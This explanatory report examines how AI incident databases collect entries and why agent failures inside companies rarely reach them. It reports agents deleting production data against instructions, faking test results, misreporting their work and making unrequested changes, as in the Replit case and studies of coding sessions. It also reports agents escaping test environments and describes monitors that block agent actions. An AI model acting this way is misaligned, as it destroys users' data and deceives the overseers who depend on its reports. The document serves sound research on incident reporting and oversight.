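# What AI incident databases built on news reports miss inside companies

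## How AI incident databases get their entries

An AI incident database is a public catalogue of events in which an AI system reportedly caused harm or nearly did. Such databases follow examples from older industries. Aviation authorities collect accident reports so that designers can prevent similar accidents, and in computer security, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme gives each catalogued software weakness a single shared identifier. The team behind the AI Incident Database (AIID), one of the best-known catalogues, makes the comparison with transport on its website. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, AIID editors Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) name the security programme as an inspiration and describe the goal as making similar incidents less likely to recur.

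One well-documented story may be enough to prevent a repeat, but other uses require more from the data. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list finding new kinds of risk, checking whether safety measures work and estimating risks for insurance policies. An insurer needs to know how often something happens, and can learn that from a catalogue only if it knows how events get into it and which are left out.

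The difficulty grows as companies hand work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a company's own software. Agents sometimes misbehave, meaning they act against their instructions or outside their permitted scope, whatever the cause and whether or not harm follows. When this happens in private deployment (inside an organisation), the public sees neither the system nor its records. Atherton and McGregor (2026) acknowledge in the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that their collection may underrepresent harms inside private organisations, but do not estimate by how much.

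### What counts as an incident

As of July 2025, Wei and Heim found no consensus on what an AI incident is. Their working definition covers both events that caused real-world harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not.

The AIID's definition is close to this. It covers alleged harm and near harm to people, property or the environment where an AI system is implicated. The editors record what public sources claim and do not investigate events themselves, so the harm need only be alleged. To decide whether a system is implicated, they ask whether that particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. They put vulnerabilities and general concerns not tied to an event in a separate class called issues.

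Atherton and McGregor count an event as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage, which is narrower than everyday usage. They include a case where a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not one where the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. Applied to agents, the rule would include a deletion that a colleague happened to interrupt and exclude one that a built-in permission check blocked. Atherton and McGregor also presume against including routine downtime, ordinary inconvenience to customers, and errors that stay inside testing or private drafting.

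The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* counts an event as an AI incident only if it caused actual harm, directly or indirectly. The harm may be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It classifies an event that could plausibly lead to such harm as an AI hazard. A near miss that AIID editors would file as an incident would therefore normally appear in AIM as a hazard.

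The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) started in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open public-interest resource, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) quotes the repository's definition of an incident: a sudden event that "becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. Read literally, this definition excludes any failure that a company keeps to itself, so the absence of such a failure would not count as a gap in the repository's incident records. The repository also covers controversies, such as the one over Adobe's training of its Firefly image model on competitors' images.

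### Who finds the material and who decides

Anyone may submit a report to the AIID, and the organisers ask people to do so when in doubt. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), which AIID executive director Sean McGregor co-wrote, reports 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and 934 from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Most submissions are news articles, with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. Correspondence with contributors indicated that most send in articles about incidents that they happen to read, and some also run keyword alerts and searches.

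The contents of the AIID now depend largely on what one well-informed reader comes across, so the search is narrower than the figure of 123 people suggests. In July 2026, the leaderboard on the AIID's website credited Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, with 3,336 reports, more than half of all submissions, and with 902 new incidents. Two years earlier, more people shared the work. Atherton had contributed 149 incidents, or 23% of the total, according to figures that Agarwal and Nene drew from the database in 2024.

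Human editors then check whether each submission describes a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether that system helped cause the event, whether harm or credible near harm followed, and whether the evidence is adequate. They prefer to base a record on a primary public document, such as a regulator's notice, a court filing or a company's own disclosure, followed by independent reporting. They accept a firsthand social media post when it is the only direct evidence. A bug ticket, an entry in an organisation's internal system for tracking software faults, could support a record only if somebody published it. For each incident, the editors also name the provider, which supplies the AI system (the editors call it the "developer"), and the deployer, which uses it.

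AIM draws its entries from news articles and does not yet take submissions. Event Registry, a news intelligence platform, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same event into clusters. The OECD retrieves the clusters with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day. In the procedure the OECD has used since November 2024, a small language model discards clusters that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incident, hazard or unrelated based on a summary. The models then classify the individual articles, and the most common article label overrides the cluster's label. Another model writes the title, summary and other details. The OECD reports around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another, so between 1% and 3% of the clusters become entries. It is developing an open submission process and plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory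 authorities. Until then, AIM can include only events that the press has covered.

AIAAIC's methods are closer to the AIID's. Anyone may submit a case, and reviewers check it against a user guide. The organisers say on the public submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, that they are particularly interested in cases with demonstrable harm or in which a lack of transparency contributed to a backlash. Agarwal and Nene submitted a different incident to each database to learn how it worked. They note that reporting to both is voluntary and brings the reporter no reward.

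The databases differ greatly in size. In the first half of 2026, Mengesha and colleagues reported 1,460 incidents in the AIID, compared with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM. Agarwal and Nene counted 905 entries in AIAAIC on 5 May 2024, when the AIID held 657. AIM's figure includes duplicates and general trend stories, and Mengesha and colleagues think it likely that AIM and the AIID draw on substantially overlapping sources, so AIM's larger total does not mean that the OECD captures many times more events.

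*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a newer catalogue that covers only AI agents. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 channels, including existing incident databases, security advisories, vendors' disclosures, legal records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates into 487 records. Of these, 285 are weaknesses that someone disclosed responsibly or that researchers demonstrated. Only 92 are safety failures without an attacker, the category nearest to misbehaviour, and in 87 of those a real party suffered a real consequence. Near misses hardly appear, more likely because narrow escapes rarely reach the public than because agents seldom come close to damage without causing it. Kumar and colleagues warn that their sources overlap and are not a random sample, so they cannot use duplicate reports to estimate how many events nobody disclosed.

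### Six filters between an event and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel with six filters, conditions that an event has to meet one after another:

1. *Detection.* The harm occurs and somebody could notice it. An agent that quietly drops a few hundred rows from a large table may get no further than this.
2. *Attribution.* Somebody recognises the harm as an AI failure, and does not put it down to a colleague's slip or an ordinary software fault.
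3. *Recording.* Somebody or something creates a record, and the record survives. A log that the system erases after a month is of no use to anyone who asks later.
4. *Disclosure and reporting.* The record reaches a person who reports it. In a company this usually means that information has to leave the building.
5. *Capture.* The database picks up the report, because a contributor submits it or because the software retrieves it from the news.
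6. *Scope.* The report fits the database's definition of an incident.

An event must pass all six filters to become an entry, and the chance that an event of a given kind does so is its inclusion probability. Some filters are easier to study from outside than others. AIID editors can review the submissions they rejected as out of scope, and researchers can compare the news with the database to see what contributors overlooked. For an event that failed at one of the first four filters, there may be no public document to examine.

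Mengesha and colleagues roughly sort events by how likely they are to enter a database. Harm is most likely to be included when it is sudden, dramatic, novel and clearly caused by AI, and when the person harmed is vocal, well-resourced and English-speaking. Their examples are an American chatbot whose shocking output spreads on social media until the company issues a statement, and a fatal autonomous-vehicle collision that a regulator investigates. Events have a moderate chance when people detect and record them but attribution or disclosure is difficult. These include algorithmic bias cases that claimants take to court, incidents that surface in academic surveys, and terrorism-related incidents that governments suppress for national security. Their example of an event with a low chance is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes.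 No single claimant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the system before anyone has identified the pattern.

An agent's failure inside a company does not fit clearly into any of these groups. It can be as sudden as a collision, but there may also be an incentive not to disclose it and little or no institutional record of it. Mengesha and colleagues associate both of these features with low inclusion.

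These unequal chances produce sampling bias, a systematic difference between the recorded events and all events. If every event had the same 1% chance of becoming an entry, a database would be small, but its mix of events would be about right. When a viral chatbot answer has a good chance and a deleted internal table has almost none, the mix is also wrong, and adding entries by the same route doesn't correct it. MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify AIID reports, carries a notice that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable.

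Bias is one of two obstacles to reading a count as a measure of risk. The other is exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could occur. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes together three things, which one can write as a product:

expected entries = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × inclusion probability

A doubling of entries could come from a doubling of any of the three. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of conversations in which American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encourages them or fails to discourage them. Matching entries in the AIID rose from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025. Using OpenAI's published percentages and estimates of user numbers, they estimate that chatbots failed in this way in about 2.4 million of roughly 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, and in about 4 million of roughly 12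 million in 2025. On these estimates, the failure rate fell from about 60% to a third while entries rose sixfold. The estimates are rough because they apply one company's percentages to every chatbot, but they show how entries can rise sharply even as the failure rate falls. For most types of AI harm, they add, data on deployment and use either do not exist or are not public.

### The Replit deletion

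One agent failure that passed all six filters happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent writes programs from plain-language instructions. He wrote publicly about the experiment as it went along, including in a blog post of 12 July mentioned in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). Then the agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the running software. Fortune (2025) put the loss at data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to the editors' summary on the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent had been told repeatedly not to make changes, reportedly produced fabricated test results and fake data, and delayed the recovery by wrongly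 claiming that a rollback was impossible.

Lemkin posted about the deletion on X on 18 July and shared screenshots of the agent's account of what it had done. SFist (2025), a San Francisco news site, reproduced his message. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X two days later. His statement, quoted in California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, begins "We saw Jason's post". Masad called the deletion unacceptable, said that the company had backups, and promised a refund and a postmortem. He said he contacted Lemkin as soon as he saw the matter on Friday morning, which was 18 July, the day of the post.

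The databases soon recorded the event. The AI Incident Database lists it as Incident 1152, dated 18 July, with five reports attached and Atherton as editor. AIM's entry, the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), is dated 19 July. Its explanation of the label refers to permanent data loss, which is hard to reconcile with Masad's statement that users could restore a project with one click. Kumar and colleagues open their paper on the agent registry with the same case.

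Lemkin got the event through most of the filters himself. He was working with the agent, so he noticed the loss and knew what had caused it. He kept screenshots, had an audience, and had no reason to protect Replit's reputation. The press then reported the deletion, and the databases recorded it. Replit might have published an account without him, but nobody outside the company can tell. The public record shows its chief executive responding to a customer who had already made the deletion public.

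AIID editors list Replit as both developer and deployer, and SaaStr among the harmed parties. SaaStr could also be called the deployer, since Lemkin had put the agent to work on his own project. Either way, Lemkin, who watched the agent fail, was outside Replit. If a company instead runs a coding agent on its own internal systems, the agent might delete a live table during a freeze, and an engineer might restore it from a backup within the hour. The engineer may or may not open a bug ticket, and no customer, supplier, victim or regulator will have seen the event.

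## Where AI agents work and who can see them fail

If most agent use takes place inside companies, the databases cannot cover most of the settings where agents fail. Published figures make that plausible but only partly support it.

### What the usage figures count

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, come closest to measuring directly where agents work. They surveyed people who build agents and kept the 86 systems that were in production or pilot use. For 67 of these, the builders named the main users, who were the company's own employees in 52% of cases, external customers in 40% and other software in 8%. Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams and heard that companies deploy agents internally first because errors there do less damage and staff are on hand to check the work.

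A bare majority of 67 systems is weak evidence for "most". Sampling error alone is about 12 percentage points either way. Pan and colleagues also recruited respondents through events, an online course and professional networks, so they do not present the results as fixed estimates of prevalence. Counting systems also gives small and large ones equal weight. Of the surveyed systems, 43% served hundreds of users a day, while 26% served between tens of thousands and over a million. If the largest systems mostly serve customers, as seems likely, customers make up far more than 40% of the people who use agents.

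The consultancy McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) draws on 1,719 survey responses from May and June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said theirs was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives the breakdown by function. IT leads at 12%, followed by knowledge management at 11% and software engineering at 10%, and manufacturing comes last at 3%. The leading functions mainly serve a company's own staff, which fits the idea that agents work out of public view.

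However, a company with one widely used agent counts the same in such a survey as a company with thousands. ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* reports that 51% of UK firms in a poll by the software vendor ServiceNow ran between 100 and 999 agents, and 38% ran 1,000 or more.

Companies that supply the models can measure use directly. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, sorts conversations into work, personal use and coursework. According to its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), personal use made up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends in its chat product and Cowork, a companion product for longer tasks. The share was lower in Claude Code, its coding agent, and in its programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to call the model.

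Agents used for work are not always deployed privately. A freelancer who builds a client's website with Claude Code is working, but the client may well see the agent's mistakes. A bank's internal document checker and a shop's public chatbot can both use the API, and both count as work. In September 2025, Anthropic found that 77% of business use through the API followed patterns of automation, in which the user hands over a task instead of working through it with the model, compared with about half on its chat site. This suggests that people watch API agents less closely, but it doesn't show whether customers see the results. API revenue doesn't show how much use is private either, because some of the products built on the API face the public. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive says that most of the company's revenue comes through the API,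 from companies that use its models within their own products.

Counts of commits (saved changes to a code base) on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, give a rough estimate of how much programming outsiders cannot see. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that Claude Code makes 2.6 million public commits a week on GitHub, or 4.5% of all public commits there. That implies about 58 million public commits a week, while the article puts GitHub's total at 275 million. If the two figures cover the same period and count commits in the same way, nearly four in five commits go to repositories that outsiders cannot read. Agents may write a larger or smaller share of the code in those repositories than in public ones.

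Researchers who study coding agents at work face the same barrier. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat*, all from public repositories whose developers had chosen to publish their logs.

The choice of unit can reverse the answer even within one company. Suppose a retailer runs two coding agents for 100 engineers and one support agent for 100,000 customers. Each engineer starts ten sessions a day, and each session uses 2 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Each customer has one session a day of 5,000 tokens. The internal share is then:

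| Unit | Internal share |
|---|---|
| Systems | 67% |
| Users | 0.1% |
| Sessions | 1% |
| Tokens | 80% |

The numbers are invented, but the gap in tokens is realistic. Baumann and colleagues found that when an agent wrote nearly all the code, it used a median of 2.7 million tokens for every 100 lines that the developer kept. The number of tokens or actions is probably a better measure of exposure to misbehaviour than the number of users, because every command an agent runs is another chance for something to go wrong.

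Based on these sources, most use of coding agents is probably for work, and employees are probably the main users of about half of deployed systems. But none of the sources measures what share of all agent activity is private, so they do not establish that most agent use happens where outsiders can't see it.

### Who could notice a failure

What matters for a database is whether there is an outside party, someone beyond the organisation running the agent who could notice a failure and report it. Deployments differ in this respect even within one company:

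| Deployment | Outside party | Trace of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Any user | Screenshots and shared conversations |
| Agent serving customers | The customer affected | Emails, charges, missing data, a complaint |
| Agent acting on another firm's systems | The other firm, and perhaps its customers | The other firm's access logs and security alerts |
| Assistant used only by employees | Usually none | Session history, perhaps a bug ticket |
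| Unattended background process | Usually none | Automatic logs and altered data |

A public chatbot's failures are the easiest to observe. Many people use the same system, and anyone who sees a strange answer can try to reproduce it and post screenshots that the company doesn't control.

When an agent serves customers, each customer sees only their own case. If the agent wrongly refuses someone a refund, that person has an email to show and a reason to complain, but a customer who receives too large a refund may keep quiet. Customers may also not know that an agent was involved. Pan and colleagues found that even outward-facing systems typically support human experts, who check the output before it goes further. A mistake the expert misses then looks to the customer like the expert's own.

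When an agent acts on another firm's systems, that firm has a strong reason to investigate and its own logs, which the agent's operator cannot delete. A failure that begins inside a developer can also spread to another firm's systems. ITPro reports that OpenAI's agents escaped isolated test environments in 2026 and breached other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and mentions similar cases involving agents at Anthropic and Meta. But the victim may find evidence of an intrusion without being able to tell that an AI agent caused it.

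When only employees use an AI assistant, the people who see it fail work for the company. Common uses include coding and office work. When Anthropic surveyed organisations about where agents had the most impact outside engineering, 60% named data analysis and reporting, and 48% named the automation of internal processes. If an assistant overwrites a colleague's spreadsheet, the employee can restore an earlier version and nobody outside the company will know. Customers might notice a consequence, such as a late delivery, but deliveries are late for many reasons, and customers would have no sign that an AI system was involved.

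When an agent runs unattended in the background, there may be no one even inside the company who sees it fail. In 15 of the 20 deployments that Pan and colleagues studied in interviews, the agent could work without anyone waiting for its answer, and some teams processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. If an agent fills in 300 supplier records overnight and gets 20 of them wrong, the first person who could notice is whoever next opens one of the 20, and that person may miss the error if the entry looks plausible. Sometimes a company's security staff do not know that an agent is running. This kind of use may be growing at the expense of more visible kinds, since Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes coding tasks moving from its chat site to more automated API workflows.

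An outsider may still see an agent fail if the agent runs on another company's model, because its work usually passes through the model provider's servers and the provider may check it. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of its developer documentation, describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions in consequential situations, such as destructive changes or transfers of sensitive data, and can stop the conversation. OpenAI cautions that a flag only means that somebody should look at what the agent did, and that the system can miss problems. A provider could therefore learn of a failure that no customer or victim ever sees, but it has commercial reasons to keep its clients' failures confidential.

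### Developers' use of their own models

When an AI developer runs agents for its own research and engineering, the provider and the deployer are the same organisation, and the exception no longer applies. Such use is extensive. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* relays figures from Anthropic for August 2026, when about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000.

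That comes to at least 21,000 blocked decisions in a month at a single company. Outsiders cannot tell how many of these were misbehaviour and how many were false alarms. The AI Incident Database would probably leave out nearly all of them because a built-in safeguard stopped them. The figures are more useful as a measure of exposure, since they show one organisation's agents taking an enormous number of actions where no customer is watching. They also show that a company can closely monitor private use even when no outside parties are involved.

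AI developers can hide the failures of unreleased models more completely, because no customers use them. If a released model tends to delete files, one company can hide its own experience of the problem, but thousands of other customers use the same model, and one of them may publish theirs. The database would still undercount the deletions, but the public would at least know that they happen. Unreleased models may also be more capable than anything on sale, and therefore able to do more damage. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a comment that describes developers' internal models as more powerful than the public ones.

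Internal use can also expose kinds of failure that testing did not. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited and monitored use inside the company, staff saw unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed. In this case, OpenAI's employees were best placed to discover a new type of failure, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

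Even a company that monitors its models can take weeks to discover an incident. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company will disclose misaligned behaviour and came with six reports from the previous six months. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI details six cases of AI models exhibiting 'misaligned' behavior* places them in training and evaluation. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, OpenAI discovered one incident 22 days after it occurred on 18 July and another ten days after it occurred on 15 May. An outsider without access to the logs could not have found either sooner.

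Almost everything the public knows about AI's role in building new AI comes from "patchy, voluntary releases", according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Outside researchers can learn more, but only if a company invites them in. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, interview its staff and review internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. METR was studying the pace of development rather than counting incidents. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

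Anthropic has also said that it will embed evaluators from several outside organisations. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that they will have access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of its employees. Outsiders would then be able to observe a private deployment, but whether anything they saw could reach a database would depend on what the company let them publish.

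## Who notices misbehaviour inside a company and what gets written down

Before a company can decide what to let outsiders see, somebody inside it has to notice the misbehaviour, recognise that an agent was responsible, and leave a lasting record. These are the first three filters, detection, attribution and recording, and an event can drop out at any of them without anyone trying to hide it.

In an invented example, an insurer runs an agent overnight to remove duplicate customer entries from its internal database. The agent's instructions forbid it to change the claims table, but one night it deletes 4,000 rows from that table and reports that the clean-up succeeded. The next morning, a data analyst sees that a weekly report contains too few claims and restores the table from a backup. No customer notices. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, the event might qualify as a near harm because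 a person, not a built-in safeguard, undid the damage.

### Noticing the failure

The analyst noticed the deletion because the weekly report happened to use the claims table and to be due that day. If the agent had deleted only claims settled six years earlier, the first person to notice might have been a claims handler answering a letter the following spring, when the insurer might no longer have had the backup. The analyst might also have restored the database for an unrelated reason, such as a failed disk, and undone the deletion without knowing it. Anyone who relied on the agent's own report would have thought nothing was wrong.

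Most of the evidence on how often people catch such failures comes from programming, because some developers publish full logs of their sessions with agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public code repositories, covering September 2024 to April 2026. In about 12,200 of the sessions, developers used an agent inside a code editor such as Cursor. In the rest, they used a terminal agent, mostly Claude Code.

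Tang and colleagues counted a failure, which they call misalignment, only if the developer then corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session in full, because a complaint in a developer's eighth message may make sense only beside an instruction in the third. It extracted candidate episodes with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, the model rejected almost half of the 29,896 candidates. In some, the developer had shown no dissatisfaction, and in others the claim depended on files or actions missing from the log. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% genuine.

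The episodes took seven main forms, and one episode could have several:

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or system | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% |
| Ran a malformed command or tool call | 2.9% |

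Broken constraints and actions beyond the request are the closest matches to misbehaviour, since faulty code is a failure but not misbehaviour. Together, the two categories account for between 38% and 49% of the episodes, depending on how far they overlap. Many of these episodes were minor, such as when agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, or turned a small database change into a full migration. In the serious ones, agents ran destructive commands without authorisation, including changes to cloud infrastructure that put users' data at risk.

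The insurer's agent both broke a constraint and misreported its work. Tang and colleagues found this combination in 27.6% of the misreporting episodes, or about 1,000 cases and 6% of all episodes. A false report need not be meant to deceive. Agents often claimed without checking that a test or upload had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed that it had failed.

Few of the episodes did lasting damage. In 90.5% of them, the developer lost only time and trust. In 1,372 episodes (8.5%), the agent damaged a system, and in 11 of those the damage was hard to reverse. About three quarters of the damage stayed within the code or task at hand. In the other 332 episodes (2% of the total), it reached the wider project, the computing environment or something external, such as when an agent published the wrong page to a live website. Damage spread this way in 41% of the damage cases from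 terminal sessions, compared with 16% of those from code editors. The model's severity labels matched the experts' only 64% of the time, so the figure of 11 is especially uncertain.

Damage was rare partly because these developers were watching closely. Most conversations did not show whether the problem was resolved. Of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself unprompted in 3% and after the developer objected in 91%. When an agent works overnight at an insurer, nobody is there to object until morning. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample underrepresents private projects and internal company use, because it includes only developers who chose to publish their logs.

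Baumann and colleagues, whose SWE-chat dataset also comes from volunteers, found that users of Claude Code interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts. The agent stopped to ask for clarification on only about 3%. Users also push back when code simply doesn't work, so the first figure is not a misbehaviour rate. It is also not fully independent of the larger study, which took 5,785 of its sessions from an earlier version of SWE-chat. It does show that keeping agents on course depends heavily on active users. Baumann and colleagues add that users typically catch errors only when they inspect the output.

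Pushback data miss failures that the developer did not notice. A developer who never sees that a file is missing won't complain, so the session looks like a success. The data also miss failures that a developer notices but fixes by hand without telling the agent. Tang and colleagues expect the data to miss some kinds of failure more than others, because people tend to object when an agent breaks a rule or does too much, but may quietly repair a small bug.

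Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message declined, while broken constraints and misreporting made up a growing share of them. This fall in pushback could mean that agents improved or that developers watched them less closely. Closer observation may also explain why code editors had 0.132 episodes per message and terminals had 0.051. Developers tend to delegate larger pieces of work in the terminal, so they may see fewer of the agent's mistakes as it makes them.

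Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, looked for unnoticed failures by having a language model review conversations. It labelled a failure visible if the user reacted to it and invisible if the user did not. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) applies this distinction to users with different levels of skill in using AI. Among the least fluent users, 85.6% of failures were invisible, compared with 22.1% among highly fluent ones. The fluent users had fewer invisible failures but more failures overall, because they had so many more visible ones.

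If the same holds inside companies, a firm with skilled and attentive staff could record more agent failures than a careless firm running the same agent. However, these were general conversations with AI systems, not company agents at work. A reader can also find only what appears in the conversation. The insurer's agent reported success, and a reader who saw only that report would have had no reason to doubt it.

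TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which only 48% said they always check AI-generated or AI-assisted code before committing it. SonarSource, which sells code-scanning software, ran the survey. Even a developer who does check may look only at whether the agent finished the task. The insurer's agent might have passed that check, since it could have removed every duplicate customer correctly and also deleted the claims.

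In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested agents for this kind of hidden damage. They used 115 real code repositories to build about 7,400 tasks, such as deleting a named file, moving a function to another file, or running a function and reporting the result. They applied 11 checks to what the agents did. One tested whether the code still had valid syntax, and six compared the code or files with the original or a correct version. For the other four, a language model read the agent's logs and judged, for instance, whether the agent had changed the computing environment more than the task required.

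The results for Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5 show the gap most clearly. On file-management tasks, it failed to meet the objective in 2% of cases but deleted files without being asked in 12%. If both figures cover the same runs, it met the objective but also deleted files without being asked in at least 10% of them. On tasks that involved running or testing code, it failed to meet the objective in 0.5% of cases and made unnecessary changes to the environment in 28%. Someone who checked only whether the task was complete would have approved nearly all of these runs.

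The paper's most striking figures are weaker evidence about agents in general. The highest rate of failing to read the right files, for example, was 98.5%, and it came from one open-source agent framework running Gemini 2.5 Flash on one type of task. Most of the models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The language model that judged whether an agent had met the objective agreed with human reviewers only 72% of the time. Many of the violations were also trivial, such as leaving behind a test script nobody had asked for. Do and colleagues show that checking the finished task can miss an agent's other actions, but constructed tasks cannot show how often this happens inside companies.

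A company that systematically reviews its agents' activity does not have to rely on users to notice failures. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it had monitored tens of millions of sessions with its internal coding agents. It said it received about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many from deliberate tests, and none at the highest severity level. It also reported finding cases that employees had not reported.

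This evidence is unusual because the count covered nearly all of the company's internal coding sessions. It found fewer than one moderate alert per 10,000 sessions. Tang and colleagues found about 30 broken constraints per 100 sessions, but they counted an agent that asked one question too many, which OpenAI is unlikely to have treated as a moderate alert. The difference between the two rates reflects the thresholds more than the agents' behaviour. The cases that employees had not reported matter more here, because they show that staff reports alone would have missed some incidents even at a company whose staff know the technology well.

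OpenAI counted its own failures using its own severity levels, and outsiders cannot check the count. The count also predates the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, so the absence of top-level alerts in March is weak evidence of how later agents behaved.

### Deciding what caused it

The analyst at the insurer now knows that rows are missing, but not why. The database log lists the deletion under a service account, a login for software instead of a person, which the agent shares with two older scripts. She might suspect one of the scripts and look no further. If she does trace the deletion to the agent, she may write down only one of three true explanations: the account should never have had permission to delete claims, the employee who set up the agent gave it more access than it needed, and the agent disregarded an explicit instruction.

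The permission setting is the most convenient choice because the insurer can correct it that afternoon, whereas nobody there can retrain the model. Correcting it is also sensible engineering. When Do and colleagues added written rules of conduct to the agents' prompts, the average violation rate hardly changed, from 12.8% to 13.0% with one agent and from 18.2% to 17.0% with another. Giving the agents narrower, purpose-built tools reduced the rates to 10.5% and 15.8%. A team that wants to prevent a repeat therefore has good reason to concentrate on access. But if the team also records access as the cause, its account leaves out the agent's disobedience.

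The cause can be hard to establish even with good records. Tang and colleagues had the developers' conversations with the agents and still labelled the cause impossible to determine in 26.9% of episodes. For misreporting the share was 48%, because the explanation often lay in the project's state or in commands that the conversation did not show. The analyst, who starts from a database log without the conversation, has even less evidence.

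People who work with agents may also blame themselves. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live website, including a database with years of course data, while using Claude Code to update it. Because of a small setup mistake on his new laptop, the software could not distinguish the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff and wrote that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent". He published his account, so readers can weigh the setup mistake, his decision to let the agent act alone and the agent's part. An entry reading "user error" in a company's ticket system would also have been defensible, but later readers would have learned nothing about the agent from it.

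Two accounts of an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, differ widely. On 19 February 2026, the Financial Times reported that a system used by customers had been down for 13 hours in mid-December. The Decoder relates that, according to four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. According to the Financial Times, whose report Reuters also summarised, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

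Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. The company said the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or a manual action, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It called the newspaper's report of a second outage entirely false. TechTarget noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that Kiro had deleted the environment.

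Both accounts of what happened in December may be correct, since a badly set permission may have allowed the deletion and the agent may have chosen to carry it out. The accounts differ over which of these to call the cause, and that determines whether the event counts as an AI failure. If Amazon's internal categories match its public statement, a search of its records for outages caused by AI would not return this one.

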